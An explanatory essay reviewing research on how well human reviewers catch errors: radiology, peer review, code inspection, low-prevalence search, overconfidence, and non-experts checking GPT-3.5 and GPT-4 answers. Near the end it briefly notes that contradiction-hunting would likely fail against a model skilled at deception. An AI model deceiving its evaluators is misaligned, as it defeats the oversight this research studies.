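A radiologist can miss a tumour because they never looked at it (a search miss) or because they looked but didn't recognise it (a recognition miss). Eye-tracking can separate the two. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded where radiologists looked while searching for lung nodules. In roughly 30% of the misses, their eyes never came near the nodule. In about 45%, their gaze rested on it long enough for them to have considered and dismissed it. In the remaining quarter, they looked at it more briefly.

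The hit rate at any moment is therefore the chance that the inspector has looked at the fault by then, multiplied by the chance that they recognize it when they look. More time mainly raises the first chance. If a radiologist misses 20 nodules out of 100, and the misses are divided as in that study, they would find at most six more with unlimited time, and all six only if they recognized each one when they looked at it.

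Errors in ordinary hospital work fit this distinction less neatly. In three-quarters of 254 errors by neuroradiologists, the radiologist failed to notice an abnormality, and in the other quarter they misinterpreted one. They were reading faster when they failed to notice an abnormality, at about 6.0 cases an hour, than when they misinterpreted one, at about 5.0. They must have looked at some of the abnormalities they failed to notice, so not all of those errors were search misses.

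Likewise, more time helps a reviewer of text who never reached the paragraph with the wrong drug dose, but not one who read it without knowing that the dose was wrong.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Peer reviewers, who assess research papers before publication, often spend hours on each one. In a 1998 study of reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*, Black and colleagues found that review quality rose with time spent up to three hours, but not beyond. The reviewers chose how long to spend, so the levelling off may partly reflect papers that were hard to review. At another medical journal, good reviews had also taken longer, but the relationship was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the reviewers.

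A well-rated review can still miss serious errors, and nobody normally has a complete list of a paper's errors to check it against. In 2008, Schroter and colleagues therefore added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers that journals had already accepted, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. Individuals varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on one paper. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives the number of reviewers as 607 and concludes that reviewers are not usually good at detecting such flaws.

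Lack of time probably doesn't fully explain the missed errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* describes a trial at the same journal in which trained reviewers took about 117 minutes per paper and untrained reviewers took 109. If the reviewers who faced planted errors took about as long, they missed two-thirds of the major errors in nearly two hours of work. Black's result suggests that a third hour might have helped, but reviewers would have had to find errors much faster than in the first two hours to catch most of the rest. Training had no measurable effect on the quality of reviews across four trials with 616 reviewers, although the results varied so much between trials that a modest benefit is still possible.

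Adding a reviewer may uncover more errors than adding an hour of review time. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, two will find about 50% of the errors between them and three about 64%. The real gain would be smaller because reviewers often overlook the same errors.

Some errors are in places reviewers rarely check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several remarked that the AI reviewers had read the code behind a paper, which human reviewers seldom do. One expert explained that doing so would "consume a substantial amount of time". Another said that a fault an AI reviewer had found in the code would, if real, make the paper's core data wrong. A reviewer wouldn't have found that fault by spending ten more minutes on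 the manuscript.

### Lines of code per hour

Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections in the 1970s, recommended that each inspector prepare by reading about 100 lines an hour, and never more than 200. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) tested such limits. Most of its data came from a course in which professional programmers reviewed their own work. The rest of the data in the table came from an established project where teams inspected code. The table shows the average share of known defects that a review removed.

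| | Faster than the limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Own code, in the language C | 42% | 52% |
| Own code, in C++ | 44% | 53% |
| Own designs, for C programs | 48% | 67% |
| Own designs, for C++ programs | 50% | 57% |
| Team inspections of code | 72% | 61% |

The limit was 200 lines an hour for the course and 250 for the team inspections. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant.

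When programmers reviewed their own code, slower reviews removed about ten percentage points more of the defects, but there was no particular speed at which reviews became effective. Each extra hour of review per thousand lines was associated with removing another two to four percentage points of the defects, after controlling for the programmer's ability, the program's size and the time spent writing it. Results varied widely between reviews, and many removed either none of the defects or all of them. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) also found that slower reviewing still helped after controlling for ability.

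Speed made no such difference in the 162 team inspections. Paulk suggests that the project had so many other safeguards that a weakness in one hardly mattered. Another possibility is that teams slowed down for code that was hard to inspect. The measure also counts only defects that somebody eventually found, so a defect that escapes the inspection and every later test doesn't lower the score.

Much larger differences in the literature are hard to attribute to speed. In *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers at one organization found 14% of the defects when they reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour, while colleagues who inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. But the colleagues also had not written the code, so they could notice mistakes that its author kept reading past.

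Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, examined 340 reviews of specifications, designs and code at the telecommunications company Lucent. The hours that reviewers spent preparing predicted the number of defects they found better than the length of the material did. The researchers modelled the relationship as

defects found = α × (preparation effort)^β, with β between 0 and 1,

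where α is a constant. If β were 0.5, for example, doubling the effort would find 41% more defects, and finding twice as many would take four times the effort. Laitenberger and colleagues offer three reasons for diminishing returns: reviewers get tired, deadlines intervene, and the defects that remain are harder to find. They chose this formula because they expected diminishing returns, however, so the fact that it fits is only modest evidence of them.

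Lucent's reviewers also worked quickly. The median piece of code had 1,450 lines, the median review used eight person-hours and most reviews involved three people. Even if they spent none of that time in meetings, each reviewer would typically have read more than 500 lines an hour, so we probably can't learn much from the Lucent data about careful reading at 100 lines an hour.

*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarizes a study by Paul and colleagues of 890 reviews for the operating system Chromium OS, in which longer reviews were more likely to have caught a security defect. This result could make time look more useful than it is, because reviewers who find a defect then spend time writing it down and discussing how to fix it.

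*Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites evidence that code reviews become less effective as the number of changed lines or files grows, and finds that the order in which a reviewer sees the files also matters. It also cites a study in which 75% of the defects that reviewers caught would have made the code harder to maintain but would not have stopped it from working. A reviewer who finds many defects can therefore have found mostly minor ones.

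### Code that AI wrote

AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the proposed changes, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

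The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, but this is weak evidence that quicker reviews did no harm. Automated reviewers were checking more of the changes than people were, and may have caught what people missed. The share also excludes faults that nobody noticed, and a subtle security flaw could go undetected for years.

In some settings, people have put more work into reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated changes receive no review.

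Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether people look longer at code merely because they think an AI wrote it. They gave 32 software practitioners four short Python files, all written by humans, and labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool. Participants looked at the same passage longer when it had the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The researchers had planted faults in the files but deliberately didn't score whether anyone found them, so the experiment can't show whether looking longer helped participants find faults. Participants had up to ten minutes for about 77 lines, so any who finished the file read at more than twice Fagan's maximum speed.

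Help from an AI reviewer changes where people look for problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Developers who started from an AI review focused on the places it flagged. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Current AI reviewers are much better than those of 2024 and would probably flag more serious problems, but developers who follow them closely could still miss whatever the AI overlooks.

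### When faults are rare

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original 2005 study, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

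One cause is that people stop searching too early. After many images with nothing to find, they get used to answering "absent" and may do so before finishing the search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a bias in the physical response that explains the effect in some circumstances. If it were the only cause, making people wait before answering should help.

People also start to demand stronger evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as such a shift. The shift is partly reasonable, because a suspicious mark is more likely to be harmless when faults are rare. Let p now stand for the share of items that are faulty. To be right as often as possible, an inspector should flag an item only if the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a faulty item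 as from a sound one. This threshold is 1 when half the items are faulty and 99 when one in a hundred is.

Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, an inspector with a sensitivity of 3 who aims to maximize accuracy will miss about 7% of the faults when half the items are faulty, as Wolfe's participants did. When only 1% are faulty, the same aim leads the inspector to miss 51% of the faults and be right about 99.4% of the time. Keeping the old standard would still catch 93% of the faults, but false alarms would reduce overall accuracy to 93%. A manager who rewards reviewers for overall accuracy therefore encourages them to let faults through. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the inspector should use the same standard as when half the items are faulty.

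*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Slowing people down did not help them find more targets. Someone who has decided there is nothing to find can wait for the timer, and someone who has come to demand very strong evidence may look at the target again and still dismiss it. Reviewers of AI work usually decide for themselves when to stop, but a minimum time per item may change little if they have come to expect no faults.

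Only one of the seven remedies worked. It interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. A company could do something similar by occasionally giving reviewers batches of AI answers with known errors and telling them afterwards which errors they missed. The errors would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to look for the wrong things.

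The bursts also increased false alarms, as would happen if people needed less evidence to report a fault. If ten of 1,000 answers are faulty, raising the hit rate from 70% to 90% catches two more faults, while each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate causes about ten more sound answers to be rejected. This may be worthwhile if a colleague can clear a false alarm in a minute, but not if each one delays a project by a day.

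## Experiments on information, incentives and overconfidence

Evaluators often spend extra time reading more about a case. In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether this improves their judgments. He divided a case file on one man into four sections, each covering a period of the man's life, and gave 32 psychologists and psychology students one section at a time. After each section, the participants answered the same 25 questions about the man's personality and behaviour and said how confident they were. Each question had five answers to choose from, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

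| Sections read | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26% | 33% |
| Two | 23% | 39% |
| Three | 28% | 46% |
| All four | 28% | 53% |

People who had read the whole file got about seven questions right, on average, but expected to get thirteen right. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999) calls the gain in accuracy from the additional information negligible and notes that similar experiments in other fields had the same result.

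Everyone in this experiment judged the same man, so the lack of improvement in accuracy could be specific to his file. The later sections may have contained little that helped answer the questions, though in that case readers also had no good reason to become more confident.

### Horse races and ball games

Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, tested experts on many cases instead of one. Eight experienced handicappers, who predict horse races for betting, looked at a list of 88 facts available about each horse, such as the weight it would carry and the jockey's record. Each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they would most want. They then predicted each of 40 past races four times, first with their chosen 5 facts, then with 10, 20 and 40.

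Collins reports in *Additional information* that the eight handicappers picked the winner of ten-horse races 17% of the time, whether they had five facts or forty, but their average confidence rose from 19% with five facts to over 30% with forty. With more facts, two of the handicappers became more accurate, three became less accurate and three stayed about the same.

Suppose a bookmaker offers to return $5 for every $1 bet on a handicapper's chosen horse. This is a good bet only if the horse has more than a 20% chance of winning. The typical handicapper would rightly decline with five facts but accept with forty, and would then lose an average of 15 cents per dollar, although their predictions were no worse.

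The handicappers also became less consistent. When they judged a race a second time, they changed their rankings more if they had more information, according to an extract from Slovic's talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020). They may have been shifting their attention between facts, which would add random error and cancel any benefit from the new information.

It isn't surprising that accuracy levelled off, because the handicappers had chosen to see their most useful facts first. The rise in confidence is harder to justify, but some of it may have come from judging each race repeatedly rather than from the extra facts. A better test would include people who judged the same races four times with the same five facts.

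Later experiments found similar results with ball games. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one, college football experts predicted the outcomes of games without knowing which teams were playing (The Health Care Blog, *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011).

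More information can lower accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), Hall, Ariss and Todorov gave people statistics about professional basketball games and asked who would win. Half of them also learned the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident, but people who knew them predicted less accurately because they relied less on the statistics and tended to back familiar teams. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

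### When there is something to learn

These experiments don't show that more material is generally useless. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) tried to create false confidence by letting people study solved examples of tasks that seemed impossible to learn. The tasks included telling whether an American or a European had written a short Latin sentence, classifying ulcers as malignant or benign from seven unexplained signs, and predicting horse races. The table shows how often people were right on new examples, with their average confidence in brackets.

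| Solved examples studied | Handwriting | Ulcers | Horse races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% (64%) | 50% (64%) | 40% (62%) |
| Two | 63% (71%) | 71% (67%) | 41% (62%) |
| Eight or ten | 77% (75%) | 76% (70%) | 42% (60%) |

The researchers were surprised to find that two of the supposedly impossible tasks could be learned. Studying ten labelled handwriting samples for a few minutes seems to have raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points and almost eliminated overconfidence. The horse-race examples made almost no difference to accuracy or confidence. People weren't randomly assigned to rows, because they chose when to attend and some rows come from separate experiments, but the contrast between the tasks is large.

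In the horse-race column, people who had studied nothing were already about 22 points too confident, which complicates the usual view that studying makes people overconfident. Fischhoff and Slovic suggest that understanding a task is enough to make people feel able to do it. By analogy, an evaluator who can follow an AI system's explanation of a contract may feel able to judge it before checking anything.

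How much someone gains from more information also depends on what they do with it. In *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013), people who gathered more information before estimating uncertain quantities tended to be more accurate. They chose how much to gather, so those who gathered more may have been better at estimating anyway. But when estimating a quantity, a single relevant fact can bring the estimate much closer to the truth, whereas a handicapper's fortieth fact about a horse probably repeats what the first five already implied.

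The CIA's account makes a similar distinction. New information improves a judgment if it corrects a key fact or changes the analyst's idea of how things work. More detail about factors the analyst has already considered does little to improve accuracy. But most of what analysts read is this kind of detail, and it raises their confidence because so much material seems to support the conclusion.

### Why confidence outruns accuracy

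One likely cause is that people count overlapping evidence as if each piece were independent. A horse's recent finishing positions, prize money and betting odds all partly reflect how fast it has been running. If its last few races were unrepresentative, all three will mislead in the same direction.

The effect of overlap can be calculated. Suppose that each item of information has strength v and random error of size s, and that the errors of any two items have correlation ρ. Someone who averages n items will be right with probability

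P(correct) = Φ(v / (s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n))),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. As n grows, the errors that are unique to each item cancel out, but the shared errors remain. Accuracy therefore approaches a ceiling of Φ(v/(s√ρ)). The next table uses invented values of 0.5 for both v/s and ρ.

| Items of information | Actual accuracy | Accuracy expected by someone who ignores the overlap |
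|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 5 | 74% | 87% |
| 10 | 75% | 94% |
| 40 | 76% | over 99% |

The handicappers' confidence rose by only about ten points, so real people are less naive than this. But they still seem to discount overlap too little. In experiments on news reports, participants were as confident in a conclusion when every report relied on the same original source as when the sources were independent, even immediately after saying that independent sources were more believable. An evaluator who asks three AI systems with similar training data about the same claim could make the same mistake.

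Tsai and colleagues suggest instead that people don't allow for their own limited ability to use the information. A person may feel that forty facts must be better than five without noticing that they can weigh only a few at once. The CIA's account cites experiments in which experts said they had considered many factors, but a statistical model showed that a few factors accounted for most of their decisions.

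Fischhoff and Slovic suggest that people may also believe a rule is valid because it comes to mind easily. They give the example of someone who reasons that "rugal pattern", one of the unexplained ulcer signs, sounds malignant. People can think of some rule like this for almost any case, so they can feel that they have a reason for their answer even when they know nothing relevant.

### Writing down reasons against an answer

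People may also look mainly for reasons that support the answer they already favour, a form of confirmation bias. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested whether making people consider both sides would help. Sixty-eight people first answered ten general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. They then answered ten more after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, which took about three minutes per question.

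With the reasons, average confidence fell from 72% to 70% and accuracy rose from 63% to 67%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, fell from nine percentage points to three. The rise in accuracy was not statistically significant by itself, so the evidence that the procedure improves confidence judgments is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

People's confidence in their answer had a correlation of 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons they wrote in favour of it, but almost no correlation with the strength of the reasons they wrote against it or in favour of the alternative. People who had found a strong objection to their answer were therefore about as confident as those who had found a weak one.

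A second experiment tested whether the benefit came from the objections or just from the extra work. Each of 200 people answered 30 questions normally and 30 while writing either one reason for their answer, one reason against it, or one of each. The calibration score in the table below is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence, normal questions | Overconfidence, with reasons | Calibration score, normal questions | Calibration score, with reasons |
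|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One against | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Writing an opposing reason significantly improved the calibration score. Koriat and colleagues conclude that working harder helps little unless people put the effort into finding reasons against their answer.

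That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. The score improved by 0.006 for people who wrote only an opposing reason and by the same amount for those who wrote both a supporting and an opposing reason, although the second was not statistically significant. The fall in overconfidence among those who wrote an opposing reason wasn't significant either, and their accuracy rose by only 1.5 points.

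People also found the task hard. Of the 66 people asked for opposing reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. An employer who adds an objections box to a review form would need to check what reviewers write in it. The structured reflection that helped doctors in some trials requires much more than a single objection.

### When deliberation makes a judgment worse

Giving reasons can also make judgments less accurate. Wilson and Schooler, in *Thinking Too Much* (1991), asked students to taste and rate five brands of strawberry jam. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the rankings of trained tasters, compared with 0.55 for students who didn't write down reasons.

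Wilson and Schooler explain the result by saying that people analysing a preference focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is, even if that had little to do with how much they liked it. But agreement with experts is a questionable test of a preference, because a student who prefers a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a factual mistake. The result is therefore more relevant to rating the style of an AI system's writing than to checking whether its figures are right.

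Sports predictions are a better test because they have right answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* describes research by Suk and colleagues that used real betting records. People who bet on a match's exact score were worse at predicting whether a team would win, lose or draw than people who bet only on the outcome. These bettors chose which kind of bet to make, but the researchers also found the effect in the laboratory.

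*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* investigates why predicting details of a game first made some predictions of the winner worse. Apparently, details that had little to do with who would win were fresh in people's minds and displaced better evidence. The research ruled out fatigue, inattention and thinking too hard as causes. A reviewer who starts by correcting an AI system's punctuation might likewise give too little weight to whether its main claim is true.

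Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed that people facing a complex choice do better if they stop thinking about it. In their experiments, people read a long list of facts about several cars or apartments, then spent a few minutes either thinking about the options or doing an unrelated task before choosing. In some of the experiments, the distracted people were more likely to choose the best option. The researchers suggested that unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought.

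Other researchers soon had trouble reproducing this result. Acker, in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, repeated one of the experiments with 98 students and found no clear advantage for distraction. A meta-analysis of 17 experiments in the same paper also found little evidence for one. Supporters of the theory replied in 2011 with a larger meta-analysis, which found a small average benefit (0.22 standard deviations) and several conditions that made it stronger. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, ran further experiments under those conditions and still found no reliable effect.

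The largest of these tests also met the supporters' conditions. In *On making the right choice* (2015), Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues showed 399 students four cars or four apartments, each described by twelve properties that appeared one at a time for 2.5 seconds. The best option had nine desirable properties and the worst had three. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word puzzles.

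Distraction gave no advantage. A benefit as large as the average that supporters reported would raise the share of correct choices by roughly nine percentage points. An experiment of this size had about a 75% chance of detecting such a benefit, by a rough calculation. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also found that earlier positive results came only from small studies, as we would expect if chance produced them and researchers published the striking ones. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) reports that research on whether distraction helps doctors diagnose has also been inconsistent.

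The distraction claim failed, but that doesn't mean three minutes of deliberation helps. The students could no longer see the properties while deliberating, so they could only go over what they remembered. In the 2012 experiments, people who could stop when they liked took only about 30 seconds, and there was some evidence that they chose better than people who had to deliberate for several minutes. Forcing people to keep thinking after they have used everything they know probably helps little.

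### Paying people to try harder

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether people answer more accurately when more money is at stake. The participants were 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Every student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different kind for a possible bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

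The questions came from six tasks in which people reliably make mistakes. In the base-rate tasks, people estimate the chance that someone has a disease after a positive test, and tend to ignore how rare the disease is. The card tasks ask which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule is true. The base-rate and card tasks each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one. The cognitive reflection test has questions whose obvious answer is wrong, and the anchoring task tests whether an irrelevant number affects people's estimates.

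Students spent about 40% longer on each question with a very large bonus than with a standard one. The smaller bonus hardly changed their response times. The table below shows how well students did across all payment levels and what the very large bonus added.

| Task | Correct, all payment levels together | Effect of the very large bonus compared with the standard one |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | Not significant |
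| Base rates, intuitive | 26% | Not significant, slight sign of improvement |
| Cards, abstract | 14% | Not significant |
| Cards, intuitive | 57% | Not significant, slight sign of improvement |
| Cognitive reflection test | 39% | Improved by 0.20 standard deviations |
| Anchoring | Estimates had correlations of 0.38 to 0.60 with the irrelevant number | Not significant |

The improvement on the cognitive reflection test was roughly seven to ten percentage points. The largest gain the data can't rule out ranges from 3 to 18 points, depending on the task. A gain of 15 points would be useful, so the experiment doesn't exclude a useful benefit on the tasks with the least precise estimates. But even with a month's income at stake, students were wrong between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the task.

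The extra time also didn't make students more confident. Those offered the very large bonus reported almost the same confidence as the others, whereas Oskamp's readers and Slovic's handicappers grew more confident. This may be because the students had no new material to read, only more time to think about the same few lines. However, the confidence questions came at the end of the experiment and carried no bonus, so the students may not have answered them very carefully.

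### Effort without the right method

Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps when people have rushed to an intuitive answer, but not when they don't know how to solve the problem. In one question from the cognitive reflection test, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings. Checking that answer shows it is wrong, because the bat would then cost 110 and the two together 120. The correct answer is 5. The students already knew the arithmetic needed to check, and a large bonus gave them a reason to do it.

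In one version of the base-rate problem, students have to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive screening test has breast cancer. 1% of women who go for screening have the cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with it and 9.6% of women without it. Students can work this out by imagining 1,000 women, of whom 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so the chance is 8 out of 103, or about 8%.

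Someone who doesn't know to compare the 8 with the 95 could study the percentages for an hour without making progress. They may not suspect a mistake, because "80%" looks like an answer to the question. A bonus may lead them to try harder, but their accuracy will stay low unless they learn which numbers to compare.

Students did much better on the card task when it was worded in familiar terms. The abstract version asks which cards could disprove a rule about numbers and colours, while the intuitive version asks which drinkers a bartender must check to enforce a minimum age of 18. The logic is identical, but students solved the abstract version 14% of the time and the intuitive version 57% of the time. Multiplying the bonus by a hundred had no detectable effect on either version.

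Experts overestimated how much bonuses would improve performance. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted a 25% improvement with the standard bonus and another 25% with the very large one. A manager who shares this expectation might spend heavily on bonuses when reviewers instead need a worked example or a better tool.

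A small trial could show whether reviewers need a stronger incentive or better training. The manager could offer them a large bonus on a random sample of answers whose errors are already known, and record both time and accuracy. If reviewers take longer and catch more errors, they had probably been rushing. If they take longer but catch no more, they probably lack a method, and the money would be better spent on teaching them one.

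## Non-experts checking AI answers for twenty minutes each

People who check AI answers often know little about the subject and must rely on what they can find out in the time they have. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with such people. In the first, participants could only question the AI system. In the second, they researched its answers online for about twenty minutes each.

### Questioning the AI system

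The first experiment offered a £6 bonus, which nobody won. Each of the 192 participants got four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. Their first guesses were right 55% of the time. They then questioned a version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and could revise their answers. Each question took about seven minutes.

Afterwards they were right 71% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time when the researchers asked it each question directly. On average, people would have done slightly better by accepting the model's direct answer, and would have saved most of the seven minutes.

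Their questioning caught some errors. The model had answered one of each person's questions wrong, and in 72 of these 192 cases the person ended up with the right answer. But an overall accuracy of 71% implies that they ended up with the wrong answer in about 103 of the 576 cases where the model was right.

In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

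Reading AI-written arguments for both answers helped participants catch more of the model's errors, but it also made them trust its answers less in general. This lower trust did not clearly reduce their accuracy on the questions the model had got right. Participants who read the arguments had a final accuracy of 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

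### Twenty minutes of online research

The second experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources, because seven minutes without any sources may have been too little. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 per question. The questions again had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the questions into a search engine.

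For each question, participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, with its reasoning. They knew that the AI was usually right but sometimes wrong. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Participants then searched online for about twenty minutes, without AI chatbots, and recorded their screens.

About half of them also got research guidance, six questions GPT-4 wrote to help people check its own answer. One Lojban problem depended on whether the right word for "cry" was "klaku" or "krixa", and the guidance suggested looking up both.

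People were right 74% of the time without the guidance and 73% with it. Accepting every AI answer without doing any research would have scored 75%. If everyone used the full twenty minutes, their research took about 1,700 hours combined.

The guidance probably failed partly because much of it was poor. Experts reviewed the guidance for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, compared with 55% of the suggestions GPT-4 had labelled high priority.

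People might direct their checking better if the AI showed where its answers were uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw one kind of uncertainty display reported searching the internet to check 51% of the AI's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. People who saw no such display did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73% too, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw the AI's answers without guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them.

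Seeing the AI's answers may therefore have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best. This is only suggestive, because the ten were not part of the random assignment, and there were so few of them that their true average could easily be anywhere from 64% to 82%. But the small spread among the others is what we would expect if most of them were following the same AI answers.

### When belief in right and wrong answers rises together

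Participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They did this before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it (and any guidance), and after their research. Comparing the second and third measurements separates the effect of the research from that of the AI's answer.

The researchers converted these probabilities to log odds. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73%, about 2 at 88%, and negative below 50%. It takes much more evidence to move someone from 90% to 99% than from 50% to 59%, and log odds reflect this.

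The table shows the average belief in the correct answer among people without guidance. The middle row is an estimate from the published statistical model.

| When people stated their belief | Average log odds of the correct answer | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 0.14 | 53% |
| After reading it | about 0.5 | 63% |
| After their research | 1.31 | 79% |

By this measure, research looks very useful, and more useful than reading the AI's answer. But the measure is an average, and it doesn't show that people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research whether that answer was right or wrong.

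Participants' confidence in the AI's answer rose more when the answer was right. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the log odds they gave the AI's answer rose by about 2.0 when it was right and 1.3 when it was wrong, between the first and last measurements. Someone who began undecided would end up about 88% sure of a right answer and 78% sure of a wrong one.

The average can improve while errors become more firmly held. In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives four answers, three of them right, and an evaluator researches all four.

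| | Belief in the AI's answer before research | Belief in the AI's answer after research |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three right answers | 73% (log odds 1) | 88% (log odds 2) |
| The wrong answer | 73% (log odds 1) | 82% (log odds 1.5) |

On the question the AI got wrong, the log odds of the correct answer fall from −1 before research to −1.5 after. The average log odds of the correct answer across all four questions still rise from (3 × 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 to (3 × 2 − 1.5)/4 = 1.125. But the evaluator sides with the AI on all four questions both times, so accuracy stays at 75% while average confidence rises from 73% to 87%.

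More generally, let a be the share of AI answers that are right, and suppose research raises the log odds of right answers by r and of wrong ones by w. The average log odds of the correct answer then change by

ar − (1 − a)w.

If the AI is right 75% of the time, research improves average accuracy as long as it increases belief in the AI's wrong answers by less than three times as much as it increases belief in the right ones. For example, average accuracy would still improve if belief in the wrong answers increased twice as much.

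The measure also rewards overconfidence. In this experiment, someone who did no research and declared 99% confidence in every AI answer would have averaged 2.3, compared with the participants' 1.31.

### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias. Participants started out believing that the AI was probably right, and may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims, even ones that didn't settle the question. For example, a legal argument can state a rule correctly but apply it wrongly, and someone who looks up the rule will find that the argument stated it correctly.

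Participants' explanations fit this account. Many took the lack of a contradiction as a reason to trust the AI. One, who had wrongly accepted that some evidence was admissible, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

An evaluator who researches an answer and finds nothing to contradict it has good reason to be somewhat more confident in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 out of 100 answers from an AI system are wrong, and that research exposes 40% of the wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Evaluators would then catch ten errors, and 75 of the remaining 90 answers would be right. An evaluator who has found nothing wrong with an answer should therefore raise their confidence in it from 75% to 83%. That increase is reasonable, but evaluators will also apply it to the 15 errors they missed.

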